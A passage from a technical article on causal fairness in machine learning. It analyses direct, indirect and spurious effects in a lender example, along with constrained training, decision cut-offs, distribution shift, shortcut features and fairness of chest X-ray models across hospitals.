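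DECAF offers three rules. The mildest removes only the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome. The second also removes indirect paths, except those through traits the publisher considers legitimate. The strictest, named after demographic parity, removes every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome. Even this rule can leave a spurious path open, because a link between sex and age that no arrow explains is not part of a directed path from sex.

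Golob and colleagues applied these rules to ten generators from four families, in 2,640 runs on the Adult and COMPAS data. They trained a classifier on each synthetic table and used it to predict outcomes for real people held out from training. This method repairs only the training data, so any association between group and background among the real people remains at prediction time.

The table below shows the total gap and the AUC before and after the strictest cut. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The averages exclude runs in which the classifier was poor before the cut.

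| Generator family | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on marginal counts | 0.210 → 0.103 | 0.794 → 0.640 | 0.234 → 0.168 | 0.662 → 0.626 |
| Causal GAN | 0.164 → 0.018 | 0.770 → 0.535 | 0.254 → 0.160 | 0.653 → 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion | 0.159 → 0.025 | 0.805 → 0.493 | 0.218 → 0.137 | 0.647 → 0.515 |
| Causal TabPFN | 0.200 → 0.056 | 0.846 → 0.489 | 0.338 → 0.104 | 0.693 → 0.536 |

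The gap shrank in every family, but by then many of the classifiers were close to guessing. A model that guesses has no group gap, so a small gap may only mean that the model has stopped working. Golob and colleagues checked this in a larger study of 11 datasets by scrambling the labels until the classifier's AUC fell as much as it had after the cut. Scrambling alone closed 98% as much of the gap as the strictest cut did for TabPFN, and 96% as much for diffusion. Under the milder rule that spares legitimate routes, the figures were 82% and 75%.

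The generators based on marginal counts use graphs without arrows, and their strictest rule forbids any path between group and outcome, including one through a background trait. Group and outcome should therefore be independent in the synthetic table, yet the classifier's gap among real people was still 0.103 on Adult and 0.168 on COMPAS. The classifier probably learned to use traits that were unrelated to group in the table but are related to it in real life. Some may be confounders and others mediators.

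Golob and colleagues report only total gaps, so their results can't be used to determine how much of the remaining gap is spurious. They also take the absolute value of each gap and, when a run has several protected attributes, keep only the largest. Finding the spurious part would require computing D, I and S from the same classifiers' predictions for the same held-out people, whose ages are in both datasets.

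## Constraining the model, and what it costs in accuracy

An engineer who changes only the data leaves the model free to find the group gap again in some trait that the changes missed. The alternative is to write the requirement into the training problem. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim look for the model f with the smallest squared error among those with no direct, indirect or spurious effect:

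$$\min_f\ E\,[Y - f(X, Z, W)]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(f) = I(f) = S(f) = 0$$

Here D(f), I(f) and S(f) are the three contributions to the gap in the model's predictions. Under a rule that sets only the total gap to zero, one of them can offset another. This version rules that out. (The theorem constrains D and I twice each, once for each order of switching the direct arrow and the mediators.)

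The constraints can't contain counterfactuals, so each uses the formula that gives the effect from ordinary records. For S, the average prediction in x1 has to stay the same if x0's mix of backgrounds replaces x1's own:

$$\sum_z P(z \mid x_1)\,E(f \mid x_1, z) = \sum_z P(z \mid x_0)\,E(f \mid x_1, z)$$

The guarantee still holds even if an unmeasured variable influences both the outcome and X, Z or W, because the predictions depend only on recorded inputs.

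### From a constraint to a penalty

A neural network learns by repeatedly lowering a single number, so engineers usually turn constraints into penalties and minimise

$$E\,[Y - f]^2 + \lambda\,[D(f)^2 + I(f)^2 + S(f)^2]$$

where a larger λ gives more weight to fairness. Suppose the repaired lender trains a new model on its repaired scores, without group membership as an input. If the model gives age a weight of b instead of 0.3, its spurious gap is 0.4b, and the best b works out at 0.3/(1 + 0.64λ). With λ = 1 the gap is 0.073, with λ = 10 it is 0.016, and with λ = 100 it is 0.002. It never reaches zero exactly.

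Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, choose λ by binary search. They train a model with λ at the midpoint of a range, compute the model's effects on held-out records and test whether each effect differs from its target. If they detect any difference, they try a larger λ, and otherwise a smaller one.

This search counts a non-significant result as success. With a few hundred held-out records, the tests would rarely detect an effect, so the search would settle on a penalty too weak to reduce the effects much. Raising λ until the effects pass an equivalence test would be safer.

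Accuracy also depends on how the engineer estimates the constrained effect. In a simulation where an unconstrained model had a direct effect of 2.19, *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) constrained the effect to between −0.05 and 0.05. The constrained model's accuracy varied across the four estimators used for the constraint.

### What the averages leave open

The constraints only hold averages at zero, so a model can satisfy them while treating people very differently. Suppose the lender's new model is allowed to use group membership. The table gives the average score for each group and age under several requirements, and the increase in squared error over an unconstrained model.

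| Requirement | x0, younger | x0, older | x1, younger | x1, older | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Total gap is zero | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.0036 |
| Ages of x1 moved to match x0 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.0103 |
| D, I and S are zero, as in the theorem | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.0131 |
| Same, with S zero for both groups | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.0225 |

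In the fourth row, age can still matter in x0 but not in x1, because the formula for S uses only outcomes in x1. Younger members of x1 score 0.09 more than younger members of x0, and older members score 0.21 less. Weighted by the ages in x0, these differences average 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0, so D is also zero. The model therefore meets every constraint in the theorem, even though belonging to x1 still lowers an older applicant's score by 0.21.

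*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* closes this gap by constraining the spurious effect once for each group:

$$\sum_z E(f \mid x, z)\,[P(z \mid x) - P(z)] = 0 \quad \text{for } x = x_0 \text{ and } x = x_1$$

With only two age categories, this forces the model to ignore age in both groups, which is equivalent to replacing Z with its mean of 0.5 in the lender's formula. The extra squared error is the squared weight on age times the variance of Z, or 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225. Every applicant's score is now 0.15 too high or too low.

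This loss of accuracy depends on how many applicants are over 40 overall, not on how much the groups differ. If 48% of x0 and 52% of x1 were over 40, the spurious gap would be only 0.012, but the loss from ignoring age would still be 0.0225.

### Cancellation that the training creates

When there are several confounders, their effects can still cancel under the two-sided constraint. The second lender's age and region effects cancel, so S is already 0 and the constraint would change nothing.

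Training can also create a new cancellation. Suppose the first lender's records show who grew up in its home region, and that 60% of x0 and 20% of x1 did, independently of age within each group. Region has no bearing on the scores the model has to predict, and the model can't use group membership. Of the models that make S zero, the one with the smallest error gives age and growing up in the region a weight of 0.154 each. Age then contributes +0.06 to the gap and region contributes −0.06. This adds 0.0128 to the squared error, whereas making S zero by dropping age would add 0.0225.

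So applicants from elsewhere lose 0.154 for a trait that predicts nothing, because penalising them reduces accuracy less than dropping age would. An auditor who checks only S would miss this penalty.

There are stricter versions of the constraint:

- **One constraint per confounder.** In an appendix, Plecko and Bareinboim give each confounder's share of the spurious effect its own constraint. Here the weights on age and region both become zero. This version also suits a ruling that allows some traits and forbids others, but it needs a causal diagram of the confounders.
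- **One constraint per stratum.** The engineer requires the same average score at every combination of background traits. Nothing is left to cancel, and S is zero whatever the groups' backgrounds. But ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain hardly anyone.
- **No use of Z.** The engineer removes the background traits from the model's inputs.

A constraint on one confounder still limits only an average over that confounder's levels, so the lender with three age bands would satisfy it despite its 20-point gap in approvals.

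### Why dropping the confounder can fail

Leaving Z out of the model may remove only part of the effect, because S includes the influence of Z that runs through W, and a model without Z can still use W.

Suppose that, in both groups, 90% of the lender's older applicants and 50% of its younger ones have stable jobs. Then 78% of x1 and 62% of x0 have stable jobs, and the spurious gap is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.184. Deleting the age term from the formula would reduce the gap to 0.064. Retraining the model without age would reduce it only to 0.087, because the weight on jobs rises from 0.4 to 0.543 when the model also uses a stable job as a sign that someone is older.

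A constrained model that takes age as an input does better. It keeps the weight of 0.4 on jobs and gives age a weight of −0.16, which exactly cancels what older applicants gain through their jobs. Both age groups then have the same average score, and S is zero. This adds 0.0529 to the squared error. Without age as an input, the engineer could reach S = 0 only by dropping jobs too, which would add 0.0801.

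This repair doesn't require retraining. The engineer can subtract the average for the applicant's age group from each finished score and add back the overall average. This gives the same formula.

However, of two applicants with stable jobs, the older one now scores 0.16 less. This removes a gap between x0 and x1 by explicitly penalising age, which a lender would have to justify under age discrimination law.

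### How much accuracy each path costs

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures the cost separately for each effect. Let R be the set of effects that a model has to remove. Every effect outside R has to be as large in the predictions as in the real outcomes. If f_R is the most accurate such model and L its loss, the path-specific excess loss of going from R to a larger set R′ is

$$PSEL(R \to R') = E[L(f_{R'}, Y)] - E[L(f_R, Y)]$$

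The total excess loss goes from removing nothing to removing all three effects. It splits into steps, because the intermediate terms cancel:

$$PSEL(\emptyset \to \{D, I, S\}) = PSEL(\emptyset \to \{D\}) + PSEL(\{D\} \to \{D, I\}) + PSEL(\{D, I\} \to \{D, I, S\})$$

The order matters. In a version of the paper's linear example without confounders, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, W is X plus noise with variance 1, and Y is X + W plus noise. The models have no constant term. Removing D first costs 0.5, and removing I afterwards costs 2.5. In the other order, I costs 1.5 and D also costs 1.5. The total is 3 either way. (The formula printed in the paper halves one term and would give 2.5.)

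Plecko and Bareinboim therefore average the accuracy lost by removing each effect over all possible orders of removal. This average is the effect's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint loss. In this example it is 1 for D and 2 for I. They then divide the average change in the total gap by the average loss to see which effect's removal changes the gap most for the accuracy lost.

Removing another effect can even improve accuracy. If D and I cancel in the real outcomes, a model with only D removed shows a group gap that the outcomes don't have. Removing I as well may bring the predictions closer to those outcomes.

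They applied the method to three datasets, using small neural networks and ten bootstrap samples:

- On COMPAS, removing the spurious effect of race cost about 6 points of AUC and reduced the total gap by 3 points. Removing the indirect effect cost about 12 points and reduced the gap by 5. The direct effect cost almost nothing.
- On the UCI Credit data, with sex as X and age as Z, neither the loss nor the change in the gap from removing the spurious effect was distinguishable from zero. There was hardly any spurious effect to remove.
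- On the Census pay data, removing the spurious effect cost less accuracy than removing the indirect one. The direct effect offered the best ratio of gap closed to accuracy lost.

On COMPAS, constraining the spurious effect gave the best ratio, removing half a point of gap for each point of AUC lost. Even so, losing 6 points of AUC is a lot for a 3-point reduction in the gap. Age predicts reoffending well among people of the same race, and a model that has to ignore age loses all of that information, although only the part linked to race produces the gap.

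Changing the data may lose less accuracy than constraining the model. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim used fairadapt on COMPAS and found that the spurious effect was not a major contributor to the trade-off between their two fairness criteria. Adapted ages keep their ranking within each group, so the model can still use them there. In the lender's table, adapting the ages loses less than half as much accuracy as ignoring them, though it leaves the effects on people's real ages described earlier.

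The paper concludes that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict from a causal point of view, although other work found little or no trade-off. This conclusion follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, since a constrained model can't do better than an unconstrained one on the same loss. But the loss compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so on COMPAS some of the lost accuracy may be accuracy in predicting police activity.

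### Tuning a model after training

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, May 2026) uses slopes instead of group averages. The method suits protected attributes such as exact age, which have too many values to compare in pairs. It requires the prediction's slope to be zero everywhere along a forbidden arrow and to match the slope in the real outcomes along a permitted arrow.

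They prove when both are possible. If X has a forbidden arrow to the outcome and W a permitted one, a fair predictor exists exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\, \partial x} E(Y \mid x, z, w) = 0$$

This means that the effect of W on the outcome doesn't depend on X. A prediction that ignores x has the same slope in w at every x, so it can match the real slope only if that slope doesn't vary with x either. Conversely, if the real mean is a sum g(w, z) + h(x, z), the engineer can fix x at a constant without changing the slope in w.

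The same applies to the lender if it forbids age and permits jobs. Suppose a stable job raised repayment by 0.4 for younger applicants and 0.6 for older ones. A model that ignores age has to give jobs a single weight, which will be wrong for at least one age group. Edström and colleagues call their condition a strong assumption in practice.

Their tuning procedure starts from a finished network and minimises three terms: the distance from the original predictions, the size of the forbidden slopes, and the change in the permitted slopes. The third term matters because other inputs can absorb the influence of a blocked one. In a simulation with the outcome −X + Z + W plus noise, they penalised only the slope on X. That slope went from −1 to 0 as intended, but the slopes on Z and W fell from 1 to about 0.5 because both are correlated with X. Penalising changes in those slopes prevented this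 but made the model somewhat less accurate.

On COMPAS, the constraints forbade direct arrows from race, sex and age and permitted those from prior offences and the degree of the charge. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66 and AUC from 0.75 to 0.69. The measure of forbidden slopes fell from 0.60 to 0.06. The permitted slopes moved by 0.05, compared with 0.38 when the procedure ignored them. By comparison, the constraints in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* led to a total loss of about 18 points. From a similar starting point, the same loss would leave an AUC near 0.57, not much better than guessing.

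Requiring a zero slope at every point is stricter than requiring a zero average, because a model can't meet it by letting positive and negative slopes cancel. But the method works on directed paths, so its guarantee covers D and I but not S. In the COMPAS test, older defendants' prior offences could still affect their predictions, so the part of the spurious effect of race that runs through prior offences was not blocked.

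### When a score becomes a decision

All of these methods constrain a score, but a lender has to approve or reject each application. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how much turning a score into a decision can widen a gap between groups. In its example, a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model that uses only the applicant's sex predicts exactly these probabilities. If the company then hires everyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%, it hires every man and no women. The cut-off adds 98 percentage points to the original gap of 2.

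For a score f and a cut-off t, they define the margin complement as the difference between decision and score:

$$M = 1\{f \ge t\} - f$$

The decision is f + M for every person, so its gap splits into the contributions of both:

$$TV(\text{decision}) = [D(f) + I(f) + S(f)] + [D(M) + I(M) + S(M)]$$

They also prove that, under the standard fairness model, the score with the smallest squared error has the same D, I and S as the real outcomes. The first bracket is then the part of the decision's disparity already present in the real outcomes, and the second is the part the cut-off adds.

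For the repaired lender, the inherited spurious gap is 12 points. The cut-off of 0.9 produces a 28-point gap in approvals, so it adds 16 points, while the cut-off of 0.6 removes the gap entirely.

A constraint on the score doesn't carry over to decisions made with a cut-off either. The model in the fourth row of the table has D, I and S all equal to zero. Among people with a stable job, members of x1 score 0.75, older members of x0 score 0.96 and younger members of x0 score 0.66. Nobody without a stable job scores above 0.56. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore approves 70% of x1 and 21% of x0.

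In their COMPAS analysis, Plecko and Bareinboim found that a 50% cut-off significantly widened both the indirect and the spurious differences between white and non-white defendants. In records from a Boston intensive-care unit, a rule that kept the riskier half of patients in the most acute unit also added to the spurious effect, making African-American patients more likely to stay. In the Census data, where the decision was about a starting bonus, the spurious contributions weren't significantly different from zero.

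A court that permits the use of a trait may not have considered whether the cut-off should be allowed to enlarge the gap. *Mind the Gap* proposes two answers. Strong business necessity requires the trait's effect on the score to match its real effect, but lets the cut-off enlarge the gap by any amount. Under weak business necessity, the cut-off may not enlarge the gap at all. If the lender could use age only under weak business necessity, approval rates would be allowed to differ by 12 points because of age, and the cut-off of 0.9 would break the rule.

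## Testing the repaired model in a changed population

A lender can repair its model, check it and still find a gap a year later, even if the model hasn't changed. S depends on how common each background is in each group, so it can change whenever the mix of applicants changes.

In the lender's unrepaired model, members of x1 lose 0.12 through unstable jobs and gain 0.12 through age. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in younger members of x1, and the share of x1 applicants over 40 falls from 70% to 50%. The model still adds 0.3 for being over 40, so S falls to 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. I stays at −0.12 because its formula doesn't use the ages of x1 members, so the total gap moves from 0 to −0.06. The loss through jobs hasn't changed, but age now offsets only half of it. Someone who watches only the total might wrongly conclude that the model has started to disadvantage x1.

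Several of the repairs have the same weakness. The table applies the same change in ages to each version of the lender's model.

| Model | Total gap, old ages | Total gap, new ages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.06 |
| Jobs repaired, age left alone | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Jobs repaired, 0.12 subtracted from every score in x1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Jobs repaired, ages of x1 adjusted by coin toss | 0 | −0.026 |
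| Jobs repaired, home region used to offset age | 0 | −0.031 |
| Jobs repaired, age ignored | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss fails because its odds are based on the original population's ages. It still keeps 43% of the older members of x1 in their category, so the lender now counts only 21% of x1 as over 40, compared with 30% of x0. Ignoring age works in both populations because differences in age then can't produce differences in scores.

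Real populations differ in these ways. The experiments in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) use records of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. One hospital in the data has younger patients and more African American patients than average, and another has older patients. These facts aren't enough to work out S, which depends on the age gap between the groups within each hospital. If both groups were ten years younger, S could stay the same.

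### Which fairness guarantees carry over

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a related change, in which the outcome becomes more common in one group. They assume that people with the same outcome and group still have the same mix of traits. A group's approval rate is then

$$P(\text{approved}) = \pi \cdot TPR + (1 - \pi) \cdot FPR$$

where π is the share of the group that would repay, TPR is the approval rate among people who would repay, and FPR is the rate among those who would default. If TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group would repay, the lender approves 50% of each. If π rises to 0.6 in one group, the lender approves 56% of that group, and a gap of 6 points appears.

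They prove that a model with equal approval rates before such a change can have equal rates afterwards only if its decisions are unrelated to repayment or the changes in the two groups have one exact ratio. Equalised odds, which requires only that TPR and FPR be the same in both groups, still holds after the change because neither rate changes.

That second result doesn't help the lender, because its applicants' ages have changed. Suppose the repaired model approves only applicants over 40. At the earlier repayment rates of 78% for older applicants and 48% for younger ones, it approves 79% of the applicants in x1 who would repay and 41% of those in x0. After the change in ages, the figure for x1 drops to 62%. So a shift in background can change error rates as well as approval rates.

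### An acceptance test

Before using a repaired model, the lender could test it as follows:

1. Set the largest acceptable size for D, I, S and the total gap.
2. Collect held-out applicants from the population in which the model will be used, and estimate all four quantities.
3. Recompute S for other plausible mixes of background in each group.
4. Repeat the estimates in each branch or other segment that matters.
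5. Accept the model only if the confidence intervals lie inside the limits, as in an equivalence test.
6. Keep measuring after deployment.

Each part needs its own limit because the original lender would pass any limit on the total. If the lender may use age, the limit for S should apply to the difference between S in the predictions and S in real repayment. The change in ages halves both values of S, so a model with the correct weight on age still passes. A model that gives age a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.3 understates S by 0.02 in the old population and 0.01 in the new one.

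The lender can estimate the gaps in the scores (D, I and S) as soon as applications arrive, because the model's inputs determine its scores. Only the comparison with real repayment has to wait for outcomes.

Step 3 needs no new data either. The auditor keeps the average score at each background, E(Y | x1, z), and changes only the share of each group with each background in the formula for S. Suppose the lender thinks that between 50% and 80% of future x1 applicants will be over 40, and between 20% and 40% of future x0 applicants. For the model with only its jobs repaired, S could be anything from 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.03 to 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. The model would meet a limit of 0.15 today, but could exceed it in the future population.

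There is also a bound that doesn't require guessing the shares. S is the difference between two weighted averages of the same numbers, so

$$|S| \le \max_z E(Y \mid x_1, z) - \min_z E(Y \mid x_1, z)$$

The bound is 0.3 for the lender. A model whose average scores differ by at most 0.05 between backgrounds can't have a spurious gap above 0.05, whatever the groups' ages. But the bound can fail if the averages change, for example because young people's jobs become less stable.

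*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests for shortcuts by subsampling six datasets to create an artificial correlation of fixed strength in the training records, then varying that correlation in the test records. An auditor could vary the link between group and age in the same way.

Segments matter because their mix can change too. In the earlier example of a lender with two equal branches, S was +0.12 in the north and −0.12 in the south, so the company's S was zero. If the northern branch grows to handle three quarters of applications from each group, the company's S rises to 0.06, although neither branch has changed. Averages can also hide poor accuracy. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides patients at a new hospital by how closely they resemble the patients used to develop the model. The model performed markedly worse for the dissimilar patients, and the usual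 single figure for the hospital concealed this.

### Monitoring after deployment

A lender that records ages by group can monitor the cause of a spurious gap without waiting for the total gap to change, but small samples limit how quickly it can react. If a branch receives 50 applications a month from each group and the true S falls from 0.12 to 0.06, a typical month's estimate will have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.12, so one month's data could barely distinguish the new value from the old one.

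Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an automatic monitor that adds up deviations from the expected gap in error rates and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In tests on simulated patients with 16 different diseases, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one cohort didn't work reliably on another.

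They also tested a diagnostic for finding the cause of a disparity. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxy traits, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and it gave no warning. An auditor who misclassifies a trait faces a similar risk. Because the data are simulated, these counts don't measure how often such failures happen in hospitals.

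### Shortcut features

A new population can also expose a shortcut feature. Suppose a comparison website ran a promotion that attracted unusually reliable borrowers during the year the lender collected its training data. The model learned to add 0.1 to the score of anyone who came through the website. If 60% of x1 and 20% of x0 came through it, and X had no influence on whether they did, the shortcut adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to S. Age contributes another 0.12, so S is 0.16. When the promotion ends, coming through the website no longer predicts repayment, but the model still adds 0.1 to those applicants' scores.

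Three kinds of training aim to prevent this.

**Invariant training** uses data from several environments, such as different years. It looks for a representation Φ of the inputs for which one final predictor w is the best in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_v R_e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. The best weight for the website changes from year to year, so a representation that contains the website can't meet the condition.

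**Worst-group training** minimises the largest average loss in any group:

$$\min_f \max_g E[\ell(f, Y) \mid g]$$

Each group usually combines an outcome with a value of the shortcut, such as people who defaulted and came through the website. A model that relies on the website does badly on this group, so training reduces the weight on the website.

**Counterfactual invariance** requires that a person's prediction would stay the same if the shortcut's value changed but their background factors did not. If A_v is the person's application as it would look with the shortcut set to v, the model f must satisfy f(A_v) = f(A_{v′}) for every v and v′. If the website affects nothing else on the form, this just means that the model can't use the website.

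These methods can reduce S if the shortcut is more common in one group and adds to the existing gap. Here, removing the shortcut lowers S from 0.16 to 0.12. But if 20% of x1 and 60% of x0 had used the website, the shortcut would subtract 0.04 from S, and removing it would raise S from 0.08 to 0.12.

The 0.12 from age survives all three. Age predicts repayment equally well every year, so invariant training keeps it. Age also helps separate people who repay from people who default, whether or not they used the website, so worst-group training probably keeps it too, though perhaps with a different weight. Nobody's age would change if they had come through a different website, so requiring the prediction to stay the same under that change doesn't remove it either. Even invariance to X doesn't remove it, as we saw with counterfactual fairness. The lender could require invariance to age itself,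 but would first have to decide on other grounds that age shouldn't count.

A shortcut can also survive testing in a changed population if it is stable enough. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses chest X-ray models that may rely on how a patient was positioned instead of signs of disease. Positioning had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both available datasets. When two features predict the diagnosis equally well in every dataset available for testing, validation can't distinguish a model that uses the wrong feature from one that uses the right one.

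Small groups are a particular problem for worst-group training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores substantially overestimated corrected models' test performance and sometimes led the researchers to choose the wrong settings. With only two validation examples from a minority group, a model can get both right by luck.

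### Reversing a correlation at test time

TabPFN is a general-purpose model for tables, trained on millions of synthetic datasets generated from causal models. This training might make it less reliant on shortcuts. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, January 2026) tested this by adding an artificial feature to four datasets. In the training data, the feature averaged 1 for positive outcomes and 0 for negative ones. In the test data, the relationship was reversed, and the feature averaged −1 for positive outcomes. The table shows accuracy after the reversal, averaged over five runs.

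| Dataset (records) | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (303) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Bank (5,000) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Adult (48,000) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Law (21,000) | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

A version of TabPFN with extra training on each dataset was within 0.01 of these figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, but the table clearly supports this only for the Heart data. TabPFN had a small advantage on Bank and none on Adult. It was wrong about four times in five on Law, probably because it relied on the artificial feature. Liu and colleagues attribute this poor result to the dataset's extreme imbalance.

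On Heart, TabPFN resisted the shortcut but kept its group gap. Its positive prediction rates differed between groups by 0.25 after the reversal, close to the average of 0.22 without the artificial feature. Logistic regression had a gap of only 0.07, but its predictions were no better than chance. We can't tell how much of TabPFN's gap was spurious, because the artificial feature tracked the outcome and not the protected attribute, and the study didn't estimate S.

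Liu and colleagues also trained the models on 500 records from which they had selectively removed certain people, such as women with long working hours in Adult. On Adult, TabPFN's gap was 0.23 with the biased sample and 0.16 with an unbiased sample of the same size, while the random forest's gaps were 0.16 and 0.12. But on Bank, both models had slightly smaller gaps with the biased sample.

### When invariance demands conflict

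A model may have to both treat groups fairly and work in new places. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, May 2026) argues that many trade-offs arise because each goal requires the model to stay the same under a different kind of change. Fairness concerns changes in the protected attribute, and robustness concerns changes in the environment.

They illustrate this with a simulation of hospital readmissions in which age is the protected attribute. Age affects laboratory results, which the model is allowed to use, and type of insurance, which it is not. Each hospital also has its own measurement artefacts, which predict readmission there but not elsewhere. They trained several models and tested them on a hospital that none of them had seen.

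A general fairness penalty, applied without a causal diagram, weakened the permitted route along with the forbidden one. It reduced accuracy considerably and did not improve robustness. A model that used the diagram to drop forbidden and non-causal inputs did best on fairness, but at the unseen hospital it came second to a model that used only partial causal knowledge and was trained on data from many environments.

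This is one synthetic example built to illustrate the argument, and it contains no spurious effect in the sense of S, because age causes insurance type, which makes insurance a mediator. It does show why passing a robustness test shouldn't count as passing a fairness test. Binkyte and colleagues add that invariant training can fail if there are too few environments or if they all share the same confounding. A lender whose branches all have an older x1 has the second problem, because comparing the branches can't show what happens when x1 is younger.

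### Models moved between hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of models moved to new populations, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston dataset and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, including worst-group training. The researchers measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease.

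Accuracy carried over well, but fairness did so only sometimes. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller gaps between age groups in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. Across the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation was negative in 5 and weakly positive in another 3.

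In a separate example, they moved a model from a Californian dataset to the Boston one. Before the move, it classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of −0.1 percentage points. After the move, the difference was 3.2 points. The error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

To get a small gap in a new population, it worked better to choose, among models of acceptable accuracy, one whose internal representation contained little information about a patient's group than to choose the model with the smallest gap in the original population. The best training method on average was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the representation and the model learns to make those predictions fail.

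Unlike the methods for shortcuts, this method would also act on the lender's age gap. If the representation reveals nothing about the group, the scores have the same distribution in x0 and x1, and the total gap is zero. But the lender can establish this only for the population it trains on. If a representation hides the group by balancing age against home region, it would reveal the group again when the ages change.

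The same research group has since examined why models moved to a new population look so reliable on average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four X-ray datasets and tested them on 71,433 images from the Boston dataset. Overall, models that were more accurate in the population they were trained on were also more accurate in Boston, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of images where the opposite was true and found one of 55,000 images, with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

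An algorithm picked those images to make the correlation as low as possible, so some reversal was expected. However, the researchers checked the result on models they hadn't used in the search, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models as the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second hospital. A correlation of −0.60 shows a tendency across models, not that the best model was the worst for each of those patients. The study is about accuracy and doesn't report gaps between demographic groups.

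Two studies give mixed support to the advice about hiding group information. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared classifiers that used different layers of the same network. The early layers revealed race least but produced the largest performance differences between subgroups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could read. With one network, the rate at which the classifier wrongly called sick patients healthy was 16.7 points higher for people under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after. With another network, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the first network's gap went from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so a small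 advantage became a small disadvantage. Neither study tested whether the smaller gaps would persist at another hospital.
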